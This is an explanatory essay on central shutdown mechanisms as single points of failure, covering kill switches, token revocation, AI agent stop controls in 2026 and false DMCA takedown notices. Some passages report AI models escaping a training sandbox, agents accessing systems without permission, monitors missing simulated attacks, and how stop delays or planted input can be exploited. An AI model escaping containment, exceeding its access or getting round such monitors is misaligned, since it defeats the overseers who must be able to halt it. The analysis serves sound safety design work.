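# Centralized shutdown mechanisms as single points of failure and abuse

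## What a central shutdown mechanism is and how it can go wrong

A shutdown mechanism is any means by which one party can halt, disable or remove a system that others run or rely on. Examples include the emergency button beside an escalator and an aviation regulator's power to ground every aircraft of one model. A central mechanism lets one party stop many systems with one order. In computing, operators often call it a kill switch. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for other organizations' websites, used a kill switch to turn off an internal test tool. The command exposed an old bug, and Cloudflare (2025) reported that customers accounting for about 28% of its HTTP traffic (ordinary web requests) suffered failures for about 25 minutes.

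The engineers had followed a written procedure, and the same switch had helped them contain earlier incidents. No attacker was involved. A central stop can also go wrong because someone steals the key to it, deceives the person in charge of it, or uses a lawful power badly. Designers have to reduce those dangers without losing the ability to stop a system that is doing harm.

### Why central stops exist

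Speed is the most obvious reason to have a central shutdown mechanism. When a faulty feature disrupted Google Cloud in June 2025, Google's engineers had a "red button" to disable the failing part ready about 25 minutes after the start and finished rolling it out within 40, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. Google also listed among the feature's defects that it had no feature flag, a setting that lets engineers turn off one function remotely. After the Cloudflare outage, the engineering blog Surfing Complexity still favored kill switches in *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), because every running system eventually behaves in ways its builders did not expect. It added that each such feature brings complexity, which creates new ways to fail.

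A shutdown mechanism's reach matters as much, especially for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks through tools such as email, code and payment accounts. One agent can start others, so stopping only the first may leave the rest running. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing agents through contracts, relies on revocation, which means declaring a credential or permission invalid before it expires. Revoking an agent's authority invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents, and does not depend wholly on the agent's cooperation. Without a mechanism like this, the power to stop a system is divided. The legal scholar Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop* that an agent's developer, its deployer and the infrastructure operator can each halt part of the system, but none of them can halt all of it. Perez also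 had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, and the models found no stop at all in roughly 80% of them.

A central stop also makes it easier to hold someone accountable. Anyone can press an escalator's stop button, and it may be impossible to find out afterwards who did. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it published an order that named the statute it was acting under. It removed the whole class of aircraft from service within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause.

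A central stop is still not sufficient. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes shutdown as a practical and effective safeguard for a model running on known infrastructure. It is weaker when the activity spans several organizations, or when people and other systems have already acted on the model's output.

### The five parts of a stop, and restoration

Any shutdown mechanism breaks down into five parts:

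1. a request or trigger, such as a complaint, an alarm or a sensor reading past a threshold;
2. a halt authority, the person, organization or key entitled to order the stop;
3. proof that the order is authentic;
4. a channel that carries the halt signal, the message that tells systems to stop;
5. an enforcement point, where the signal takes effect.

Smart electricity meters with a remote off switch show all five parts. In the design that Anderson and Fuloria discuss in *Who controls the off switch?*, the trigger is a customer's unpaid bill and the authority is the energy supplier. For proof, the supplier sends the meter a message containing a secret key *K*, signed with the supplier's private key. After that, the meter cuts the supply when it receives an OFF message authenticated with *K*, and restores it when it receives a similar ON message stating how much electricity the customer has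 bought. The channel is the network between the supplier's control center and the meter, and the enforcement point is the switch inside the meter. The security of this design depends heavily on the proof, because a meter can check a signature but not who holds the signing key. A thief with the key of a supplier with four million customers can therefore black out four million homes.

Perez divides the subject differently, asking what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. The last two questions add to the first part of the model above, because a request depends on the evidence behind it, and the person who sees the danger often lacks the authority to act on it.

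Designers and legislators often forget about restoring service after a shutdown. Anderson and Fuloria describe an attacker who sends the OFF command and then changes the meters' keys. The supplier can then no longer turn the power back on, so electricians have to bridge the meters by hand, and replacing them takes years. An emergency ON switch for every household would not solve this, since people on prepaid tariffs could use it to take electricity without paying. If a second supplier's key could also restore the first supplier's meters, anyone who stole that key could use it to spread the attack.

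A system may also be unsafe once halted. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, without applying enough hand brakes. Firefighters responding to a locomotive fire shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes then lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town, killing forty-seven people. Aviation handles the return to service better. The 737 MAX resumed flying about twenty months after its grounding, once the regulator had specified the repairs each aircraft needed before its next flight. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven had binding requirements to stop and none fully specified when operation may resume.

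### Four ways to fail

- A missed halt is a stop that was needed but did not happen or came too late. In February 2026 riders near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he later died.
- An accidental halt comes from error or malfunction, as when Cloudflare's engineers set out to disable a test tool and interrupted their customers' traffic.
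- A halt by someone not entitled to it involves theft, trespass or deception. One AI agent shut itself down for a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.
- A wrongful halt by someone who is entitled to it misuses or misjudges a real power. In 2010 a US district court blocked a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had just blown out.

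Every type of failure except the missed halt is a false halt, a stop that should not have happened. Wrongful halts by an authority entitled to order them are the hardest to identify, since people may disagree about whether they were wrong. After losing in court, the government withdrew the drilling moratorium and issued another to the same effect, and an appeals court held that this did not violate the injunction.

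### Why preventing missed halts invites false ones

Chemical plant engineers have quantified the conflict. Their automatic shutdown systems can fail to act when needed or act when not needed, according to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. Engineers usually compensate for unreliable equipment by installing more of it, but they must then decide how many devices have to signal a shutdown before the plant stops. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) evaluates the options for an illustrative device. The table restates its false-halt rates relative to those of a single device.

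| Who can trigger the stop | Chance of a missed halt when a stop is needed | False halts, relative to one device |
|---|---|---|
| One device alone | 3.3% | 1 |
| Either of two | 0.14% | 2 |
| Both of two together | 6.6% | about 1/1,550 |
| Any two of three | 0.43% | about 1/520 |

If either of two devices can stop the plant, the system misses a halt only when both are stuck, and the chance of that is roughly the square of the chance that one is stuck. But false halts double, because either device can misfire. Requiring both to agree reverses both effects. In Lundteigen and Rausand's general rule, a system that needs any *k* of *n* devices to trigger a stop can still stop with *n* − *k* devices stuck and can withstand *k* − 1 misfiring. These two tolerances always add up to *n* − 1. With a fixed number of devices, tolerating one more stuck device therefore means tolerating one fewer misfiring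 device, and improving both tolerances requires more devices.

Voting prevents fewer false halts when a single cause can make several devices misfire. Kenexis' figures fit a model in which devices fail independently, whereas Lundteigen and Rausand add a term for causes that affect all of them at once. If one misfire in twenty has such a shared cause, two-out-of-three voting cuts false halts to about a twentieth of the single-device rate, rather than a five-hundredth. People who share the authority to order a halt can also be misled together, since one well-forged email may convince two officers out of three.

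The same pressure applies to the other kinds of false halt, though nobody has measured it as precisely. An operator who fears missed halts will let more people order a stop and ask them for less proof. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and it put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Conspicuous alarms do attract misuse, and one British train operator counted 219 malicious activations in 2018. Delaying a halt helps defend against intruders but can cause a necessary halt to be missed. Anderson and Fuloria suggest that a meter should warn the household fourteen days before it switches to prepayment, which would expose a mass attack before it took effect. A grid operator shedding load in a power shortage cannot wait that long. Attackers can also target the shutdown mechanism itself. Malware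 found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 could reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

If an agency with the authority to order a shutdown may act on suspicion, it will act in time more often, but it will also order more shutdowns without good cause. Nuclear weapons pose a similar problem, which the political scientist Arceneaux describes as the always/never dilemma: the weapons should always launch when ordered and never without proper authorization. Delegating the launch decision to lower-level commanders protects against an order that never arrives, but Arceneaux argues that doing so early in a crisis endangers stability.

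Operators also cannot simply accept false halts for the sake of safety. Lundteigen and Rausand note that false halts put stress on equipment, that restarting a plant has its own hazards, and that repeated false alarms make workers lose confidence in the system. Workers who no longer trust the alarms are more likely to miss a real one.

### How far a wrong stop spreads

A single point of failure is a component whose failure or capture alone brings down everything that depends on it, such as the supplier's signing key in the meter example. Blast radius is the share of users or systems that one wrong action affects. Designers reduce it by dividing a system into modules whose failures do not spread. *Fault tolerance and fault isolation*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls these modules "fault containers". To halt everything, a central stop has to reach every module, so a mistaken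 order reaches them all as easily as a correct one.

Large services also separate the control plane, which manages the system, from the data plane, which does the system's work. For example, the control plane launches a new server, but the running server belongs to the data plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that control planes are more complicated and therefore statistically more likely to fail. For that reason, Amazon aims for the arrangement described in AWS's *Static stability*, in which the data plane keeps its last known state and continues working when the control plane is down. This protects customers from outages, but it can also interfere with shutdown. Halt signals normally travel through the control plane, so if the control plane is down, the service keeps running and does not receive the signal to stop.

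An enforcement point that cannot complete a check can either fail open, meaning it carries on, or fail closed, meaning it refuses and stops. Chemical plants commonly fail closed, so a loss of power or signal drives the process toward a safe state. After its December outage, Cloudflare said it was changing critical parts of its network to fail open, so that a corrupt configuration file would no longer cause them to drop customers' requests. Each choice suits its setting, since a plant that stops unnecessarily loses production, while one that keeps running without its safety system may explode.

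### A registry of one million agents

Suppose one company runs a registry of one million AI agents belonging to many owners. Email providers, banks and online services look up an agent's entry before accepting its requests. The registry's staff receive reports of harmful agents and decide which to disable. They sign a shutdown order with the registry's key and publish it in a status list, and the services enforce it by rejecting requests from the agents it names. A single order can name one agent, every agent built on a particular model, or all one million.

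Parts of a central shutdown mechanism already exist. Microsoft lets an organization's administrators block, unblock or delete agents from its Agent 365 registry. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) describes an architecture for agents run by different parties, in which a central Root platform authorizes the other nodes and verifies what they publish. Coordination among several Roots remains an area for further work.

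If the services fail closed, an outage at the registry stops all one million agents even though nobody has ordered a halt. If they fail open, anyone who can block the status list can keep a harmful agent running. Letting each service rely on its last copy of the list for an hour makes the first problem less severe, but it can delay every genuine halt by up to an hour.

Even when centralization doesn't change the average number of agents shut down by mistake, it makes the shutdowns happen at the same time. If each of the million agents had its own switch, and each owner turned it off by mistake one day in a thousand, 1,000 agents would be down on an average day, scattered among unrelated owners. A registry that mistakenly disabled every agent one day in a thousand would have the same long-run average, but all million agents would be down on the same day. A hospital that loses its scheduling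 agent can borrow another supplier's if the switches are separate, but not if the registry has disabled every agent.

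## How AI agents are stopped today

Several parties can stop an AI agent, because each controls something the agent needs. No single registry can currently switch off a million agents. An agent's program runs on a host computer. It sends a description of its task to an AI model, usually over the internet, and the model returns an instruction such as "search the mailbox". The program then looks up a suitable tool in a registry, logs in to it with a credential, carries out the instruction and reports the result to the model, which chooses the next step. In many companies this traffic passes through a gateway, a relay that checks and records it. An operator can break the loop at any of these points, and the results differ considerably depending on which one.

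### Where an operator can break the loop

Model providers can stop the most agents, because most agents call a model through the provider's API, the interface that accepts requests from other programs. A provider can stop every agent that one customer runs on its models by refusing that customer's requests, or stop all customers' agents that use a particular model by withdrawing it. In 2026, for example, OpenAI paused its own staff's access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It restored limited access after building new tests and adding monitoring.

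The program on the host survives this kind of stop. Commands it has already started keep running, and the program can switch to a second provider if its owner has set one up. A provider cannot stop an agent that uses a downloaded model on its owner's hardware. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data center.

The administrators who run an organization's login service usually control its agents' credentials. Cancelling a credential shuts the agent out of the email, files and payment accounts that accept it, though the agent can still query its model and read public websites. If a hundred agents log in with the same API key, a fixed secret string, cancelling it shuts out all of them. SecurityBrief reports that the security company CrowdStrike sells a product that instead gives each agent its own identity under SPIFFE, a standard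 for identifying software. Each agent's access lasts only as long as its task, according to SiliconANGLE. With separate identities, an administrator can cut off one agent without affecting the others.

Deleting a tool from the registry affects each agent least. Whoever maintains the registry can remove a tool for every agent that looks it up there, but the agents can still use their other tools. An agent that has saved the tool's address can also keep calling it, unless the tool rejects the calls. This method suits cases where the problem is the tool, such as a payment plug-in that thieves have altered.

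A company's security team normally controls its gateway and can use it to block one agent or all of the company's AI traffic. CrowdStrike describes its gateway as a central control point across the AI models and services it supports. A blocked agent's program keeps running on the host, and agents that connect directly to a provider never pass through the gateway. There may be many such agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that most organizations now have agents in use without official approval, often without their directors' knowledge.

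An administrator can end an agent's program on the machine where it runs, even if the agent uses a downloaded model. This stops the agents on that machine, or on thousands of machines if the company manages its computers from a central console. The administrator must first find out where the agent is running, and any sub-agents on other machines continue. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be stopped by unplugging one machine.

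None of these stops undoes what an agent has already done. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who calls a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button." A kill switch may not recall messages the agent has sent or reverse payments it has started.

### Cancelling a chain of credentials

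Agents that start other agents make credentials harder to cancel. Suppose a traveler authorizes agent A to arrange a trip. A starts agent B to book hotels and gives it a credential to spend up to $500. B starts agent C to compare prices and gives it a read-only credential. Each credential is narrower than its parent and identifies that parent. If the traveler cancels A's credential, B's and C's become invalid too. If the traveler cancels only B's, B and C stop, but A and its other sub-agents keep working.

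If agent A starts ten agents, each of those starts ten more, and each of those starts another ten, cancelling A's credential cuts off 1,111 agents, including A. The main attraction of delegated revocation is that nobody has to find the sub-agents one by one, but cancelling A's credential by mistake would also cut off all of them.

The method works only if services can trace a credential back to the credentials it came from. CrowdStrike says its identity product keeps track of who owns an agent and who is calling it throughout a chain of delegation. Cancelling A's credential does not invalidate credentials from outside the chain, such as a password B finds in a shared document.

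### Why a cancelled token keeps working

Many services accept a signed token, a digital pass that states what its holder may do and when it expires. The service checks the signature with the issuer's public key and compares the expiry time with its own clock. It does this without contacting the issuer, so the check is fast and works even when the issuer is down. But this check can't detect whether someone has cancelled the token. The issuer can only refuse to renew the token, which keeps working until it expires.

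If an agent receives a 60-minute token at 12:00 and an administrator cancels its access at 12:12, the token still works until 13:00, 48 minutes later. An agent making one request per second could make 2,880 more requests in that time. With 5-minute tokens, the agent would have renewed at 12:05 and 12:10, and its last token would expire at 12:15, three minutes after the cancellation, leaving time for 180 requests.

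When tokens expire sooner, the issuer must handle more renewals and every agent depends on it more. The table applies both lifetimes to one million agents, assuming renewals are spread evenly and each agent renews only when its token expires.

| | 60-minute token | 5-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Longest delay after cancellation | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Average delay | 30 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
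| Renewals the issuer must handle | about 280 per second | about 3,300 per second |
| Agents without a valid token after the issuer has been down for 10 minutes | about 17% | 100% |

The last row shows a false halt, one that nobody ordered. Agents can reduce the risk by renewing halfway through a token's life. With 60-minute tokens, every agent would then survive a ten-minute outage. With 5-minute tokens, they would all still go down within five minutes. Either way, the issuer would handle twice as many renewals.

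Delegation can lengthen the delay. Suppose agents can exchange a valid token for a new one for a sub-agent, and the exchange service also checks tokens offline. When an administrator cancels agent A, it still holds a token with almost 60 minutes left. Just before that token expires, A exchanges it for a 60-minute token for B, and B later does the same for C. The chain then runs for nearly three hours after the cancellation. Designers can prevent this by making each new token expire no later than the one it was exchanged for.

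A service could avoid the delay by checking each request with the issuer, but whenever the issuer was down, it would have to either accept requests unchecked or reject them all. Storing the issuer's answers for a few seconds is a compromise, and OpenAI chose a similar one for its research systems.

### Stop controls built in 2026

Demand for these controls grew after AI agents accessed systems without permission in several incidents in 2026, including one in July involving the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. California cited that incident when it sued OpenAI in November, alleging inadequate safeguards. By then, two members of Congress had introduced a Kill Switch Act.

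OpenAI still relies on people to stop misbehaving models. Constantin reported in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) that the company is working toward graded responses, with fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. For now, automated alerts page researchers and security engineers, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule favors false halts over missed ones. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

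Any automatic stop also fails when the monitoring that triggers it fails. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic, another AI developer, ran its own monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and reliably caught only eight.

A shutdown can also fail after monitoring has detected the problem. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got outside its restricted training environment. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown did not happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Staff would have ended it about two hours sooner if they had applied the 30-minute rule.

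In November OpenAI announced a more direct mechanism. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job that uses a model's output, including training, evaluation and data processing. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, either alert staff or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request.

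A complete stop can take up to 35 seconds because that software stores recent permissions, which stay valid for a short time. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. Control Room fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. An intruder therefore cannot keep a harmful job running by disabling Control Room, but could halt all of OpenAI's frontier model research that way. The public would probably notice little, since OpenAI's public services have their own takedown controls. 凤凰网 does not report which employees can order a stop or whether a second person must approve it.

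According to SiliconANGLE, CrowdStrike's product chief, AJ Shipley, said in September 2026 that the company had no kill switch for a rogue agent, at least not in the form customers might expect. CrowdStrike launched one on 3 November. In a press release quoted by Slashdot, the company promised that defenders could end an agent where it runs, prevent it from restarting and cut off its network access. But *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the version on sale only blocks an agent's access to AI models through a connected gateway. The company has not said when the product will be able to end agents on their hosts.

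A person has to trigger the switch. Shipley told reporters that customers could use it "with surgical precision" or shut down all AI until they judged it safe to resume, according to Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*. CrowdStrike's identity product, by contrast, monitors the text an agent receives and can withdraw the agent's access without waiting for a person. That saves time, but someone who plants suspicious text in an agent's input might be able to get the agent cut off.

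The press release mentions two protections for the kill switch: only an authorized administrator can use it, and an audit trail records every action. The audit trail helps investigators afterwards but does not stop a thief who has the administrator's password. EconoTimes, Alspach and Slashdot mention no requirement for a second approver and no cap on how many agents one order can stop. Kaushik warns that how well the switch works will depend partly on whether an attacker has compromised the security infrastructure. An accident could be as harmful as an attack, since CrowdStrike plans to stop agents through its Falcon sensor, and a faulty update to that sensor crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

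MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has an Agent Kill Switch. Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt a single request, session or agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account, and that it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it", but that assurance does not cover an operator halting the whole account by mistake.

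NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, has gone furthest in separating the shutdown mechanism from the agent. Its Open Agent Safety Platform, launched on 28 September, confines each agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment that the core of the operating system enforces. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the platform can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave the sandbox. An agent that took over its host would therefore not automatically gain control of the hardware meant to stop it. The separation gives less protection against a person with legitimate access to that hardware, who could quarantine agents that had done nothing wrong.

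### How many agents depend on the same few companies

Nobody appears to have published a 2026 count of agents by model provider or by identity service. The nearest figure concerns security software. Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon update makes the endpoint the hub for AI security* reports that the Falcon sensor detects more than 1,800 AI applications on companies' devices, in nearly 160 million installations. CrowdStrike can stop far less than it can detect, because its kill switch so far works only through a connected gateway. If the company adds the ability to shut down agents on the machines they run on, it could stop much more of what it detects.

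Any one of the services an agent depends on can stop it. If an agent needs five services and each wrongly blocks it on one day in a thousand, it will be down for about five days in a thousand. Its owner can reduce this risk by arranging a second model provider, so that neither provider alone can stop the agent. This also makes a harmful agent harder to stop, because both providers would have to act.

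Having several places to stop an agent does not guarantee that different companies control them. Microsoft supplies both the Agent 365 registry and Entra Agent ID, an identity service for agents, so a company that uses both depends on one supplier for two of them. The gateway supplier TrueFoundry has connected its product to CrowdStrike's monitoring, according to CrowdStrike, and the AI Kill Switch can also act through other companies' gateways. Two businesses that chose different gateways to avoid a shared failure might therefore still depend on the same security vendor.

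In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed a stop point beneath all of these. AI chips would run only with a valid authorization, which Axios likens to an operating license. The licensing body could then stop an AI system by withholding authorization from its chips, even if the system used a downloaded model on its owner's machines. The think tank says that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against determined attempts to get around them, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every such chip. If they succeeded, a mistake by the licensing body, or the theft of its signing key, could stop far more than one company's agents.

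## False copyright and legal takedown notices

An outsider with no password or signing key can halt part of an online service by sending its operator a legal complaint. The best-known procedure comes from the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. A copyright owner notifies a host, a company that stores material for its users, and the host usually removes the material before anyone has established that it infringes copyright. The notice is the request, and the host is both the halt authority and the enforcement point. Mass user reports and forged network complaints can have similar effects, but a copyright notice also carries the threat of a lawsuit if the host does nothing.

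### From notice to restoration

The rules are in section 512 of the copyright code, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 17*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* breaks the procedure into five steps:

1. The copyright owner or an agent sends a signed notice with contact details. It identifies the copyrighted work and the material to remove, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized.
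2. The host removes the material "expeditiously". The statute sets no deadline in hours, though the Copyright Office expects large hosts to act faster than small ones.
3. The host promptly tells the user who posted the material.
4. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. It must include the user's name, address and telephone number, and the user must accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court.
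5. The host forwards the counter-notice to the sender and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the sender reports having sued the user.

A user who objects to a takedown takes more legal risk than the sender of the notice. The sender must state that the notice is accurate, but the penalty of perjury covers only the claim to be acting for the copyright owner. The user must swear, under penalty of perjury, to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The sender can also file a notice without having registered the copyright, although owners of US works must register before they can sue.

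A host may ignore a notice. If it complies, it keeps its "safe harbor", which protects it from paying damages for its users' infringement. Section 512 also shields it from claims over material it removed in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, as long as the host follows the counter-notice steps. To keep the safe harbor, a host must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Several notices against one user can therefore lead the host to close the whole account.

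The main safeguard against false notices is section 512(f). Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice is liable for the damages it causes, including legal fees.

### Why hosts remove first

A willful infringer can owe up to $150,000 for each copyrighted work, so a host risks much more by leaving material up than by taking it down. Suppose a host believes that a notice has probability *p* of being valid. Suppose also that one in a hundred owners with a valid claim would sue over an ignored notice and win the maximum. Ignoring the notice then costs the host an average of $1,500 × *p*. If wrongly removing a user's material costs the host $100 in lost goodwill, complying costs an average of $100 × (1 − *p*). Removal is cheaper whenever *p* exceeds 100/1,600, or about 6%, so the host would comply even if it were 90% sure that the notice was false. These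 figures are illustrative, but a real host can also leave the user's loss out of its calculation.

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. Four of the services complied with every request. Another, which had a board to review borderline notices, described rejecting one as "betting the company". Some services did challenge notices, especially those that received few notices and had loyal communities. One would ask a sender to withdraw a doubtful notice, but removed the material if the sender refused.

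Counter-notices did little to correct mistakes. Only one respondent received more than a handful a year, and some large services that handled thousands of notices received none. Services told Urban and colleagues that users were afraid of being sued and knew little about copyright. Users who objected also had to give their name and address to the person who had complained about them. Search engines do not have to offer a counter-notice. Some services removed material within minutes, while restoring it took days or weeks.

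### How many notices were questionable

Urban and colleagues, with a team of law students, also examined a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests by hand. The sample came from more than 108 million requests from May to October 2013 in Lumen, a public archive of removal requests. They judged 28.4% of the sample to be questionable. About one request in 25 targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work. For example, one notice concerned a song by the singer Usher but pointed to the film *House of Usher*. About one request in 14 raised a question of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism and news reporting.

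A separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search had a higher share of questionable requests, at 70.2%. One individual had sent more than half of them, all apparently invalid, and without that sender the share fell to 36.8%. Karaganis told TorrentFreak, in *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, that people made more mistakes on average than machines, but that automation had raised the volume of requests beyond what people could meaningfully review.

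A "questionable" notice is not necessarily false, because one that identifies a song badly may still concern a pirated copy. The margin of sampling error is about two percentage points, but it applies only to notices in the archive, where Google received 99.4% of those for the months studied and YouTube's were missing. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objected that news reports had applied the result to all takedown requests. Google helped pay for the research, though the researchers report that it neither directed the work nor saw the results in advance. In one respect they probably undercounted bad notices, because reviewers could not inspect the targeted material in 26% of cases and assumed that those removals were justified unless something else suggested a problem.

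In 2023, Google put the volume at more than 600 million web addresses a year, nearly three times the annual rate in the 2013 data. Spending one minute on each address would take about 5,000 full-time employees. The total doesn't measure how many notices were wrong, but outside researchers can look for abuse because Lumen publishes the name of the rights holder on each copyright notice and the website complained of.

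### Impersonation, backdating and attacks on competitors

Google's figure comes from a lawsuit against two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien. According to Google's *Complaint* (2023), they used at least 65 accounts to send thousands of fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web pages. Google suspected them of targeting over half a million more. They appeared to be connected with websites that sold printed T-shirts, and they were trying to remove rival sellers from Google's search results.

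They did this partly by impersonating rights holders. Google alleged that they had posed as Amazon, Taylor Swift and the Los Angeles Lakers, among others. They complained in Elon Musk's name about a T-shirt bearing the words "Pharmacy Technician". Other notices came from invented companies, including "TESTTT" and "this is funny game". Google checks notices using human review and automation, but it still removed a significant number of the targeted pages. Google also linked Nguyen to an account that had posted a video explaining how to use fake DMCA complaints to reach the top of Google's search results in three minutes.

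The worst damage came between August and December 2022, when the men targeted more than 35,000 pages belonging to one large advertiser. Before Google restored all the pages, the advertiser and its sellers lost over $5 million in holiday-season revenue, and Google lost between $2 million and $3 million.

Google sued the two men in November 2023 for misrepresentation under section 512(f), breach of contract and interference with its customers' contracts. The court let it serve the papers by email and text message, according to Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024), and the men never responded. A magistrate judge rejected Google's first request for a default judgment but recommended granting its second. Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted it on 27 September 2024 in *Google LLC v. Nguyen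 et al* (2024), and permanently barred the men from sending Google false notices or creating Google accounts. Google had demanded damages in its complaint but sought no money when it requested the default judgment, TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers* reported. Since the men did not defend themselves, no trial tested Google's evidence. The order may be hard to enforce against people abroad who had already used dozens of accounts and false names.

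A sender can also fabricate evidence of ownership. Someone who wants a critical news article removed can copy it to a new website, give the copy an earlier date and report the original as the infringement. Senders who use Google's form provide a link to the copyrighted work, but a link does not prove which version came first.

Real copyright owners misuse notices too. Diebold, a maker of electronic voting machines, used them against its critics before a major election, as Loren (2011) recounts. Four television networks had McCain-Palin campaign videos removed weeks before the 2008 presidential election. A wait of at least ten business days for restoration could use up much of the time in which a campaign video matters.

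### Why the penalty rarely deters

Section 512(f) applies only to senders who knowingly misrepresent something. In *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* (2004), a federal appeals court held that a sender needs only an honest belief that the material infringes and does not have to investigate fully. A sender who makes a careless but honest mistake can therefore escape liability.

In *Lenz v. Universal*, a mother sued after Universal Music had her thirty-second home video of toddlers in the family kitchen removed from YouTube because of the copyrighted music in it. In 2016 the appeals court held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice, but that the owner's conclusion only has to be honest, not reasonable. A user who sues must therefore prove what the sender considered and believed, and most of the evidence is likely to be in the sender's own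 files.

Winning may not pay much either. A copyright owner can claim statutory damages, but the victim of a false notice can recover only proven losses and legal costs. Online services told Urban and colleagues that such cases were too slow and expensive and that the standard of proof was too high. Some cases do succeed. A court found that Diebold had violated section 512(f), and a man whom YouTube sued over false claims against Minecraft video creators agreed to pay $25,000 and apologize, according to the UBC Allard School of Law. But these cases were against a known company and a man who could be held to account, unlike Google's case.

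Urban and colleagues recommended requiring senders to swear that the infringement claim itself is accurate, ending the ten-day wait, and making it easier to recover damages. These changes would put more of the risk on the sender, who knows most about the claim, although the threat of perjury would do little to deter anonymous senders.

### The argument for fast removal

Rights holders reply that infringement is too common for slower methods to handle, and they worry about infringing material that stays up. The Copyright Alliance, which represents them, argued in testimony to congressional staff that changes in technology and business had greatly weakened section 512 (Copyright Alliance, 2020). Many pirate sites are outside the United States and ignore notices, so owners ask search engines to remove the links instead. Speed matters most around the release of a film or album, when a host that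 takes a week to verify a claim may protect very little of the work's value.

The 2013 data partly support sending takedown requests without checking each one by hand. More than 70% of the sampled requests raised no question about their validity, and over two-thirds concerned sites for finding or sharing files. Checking every request by hand would mostly delay valid ones. Rights holders also have reasons to avoid mistakes, since a false notice can anger fans and attract bad publicity.

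This argument justifies removing material quickly, but it doesn't justify the delay in restoring it. A host could remove a page within minutes and put it back the day after receiving a counter-notice. Pirates could then file false counter-notices to get their material back online, and someone would have to detect them. Waiting ten business days gives a copyright owner time to prepare a lawsuit, but a shop whose competitor has invented a copyright claim must wait just as long.

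### How the incentives changed in 2025 and 2026

The Take It Down Act, a US law enacted in 2025, has increased the pressure on platforms to remove intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including sexual deepfakes. Platforms must remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request or face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026. The Act contains no counter-notice procedure.

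The FTC can easily detect a missed removal. One complaint showing that someone made a valid request and that the image is still online is enough to establish a violation, according to Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down*. The agency's new website takes complaints about failures to remove images, whether a platform left an image online or has no removal process (FTC, 2026). If the FTC penalized one ignored valid request in ten, the host in the earlier calculation would remove any image with more than about a 2% chance of being covered by the law.

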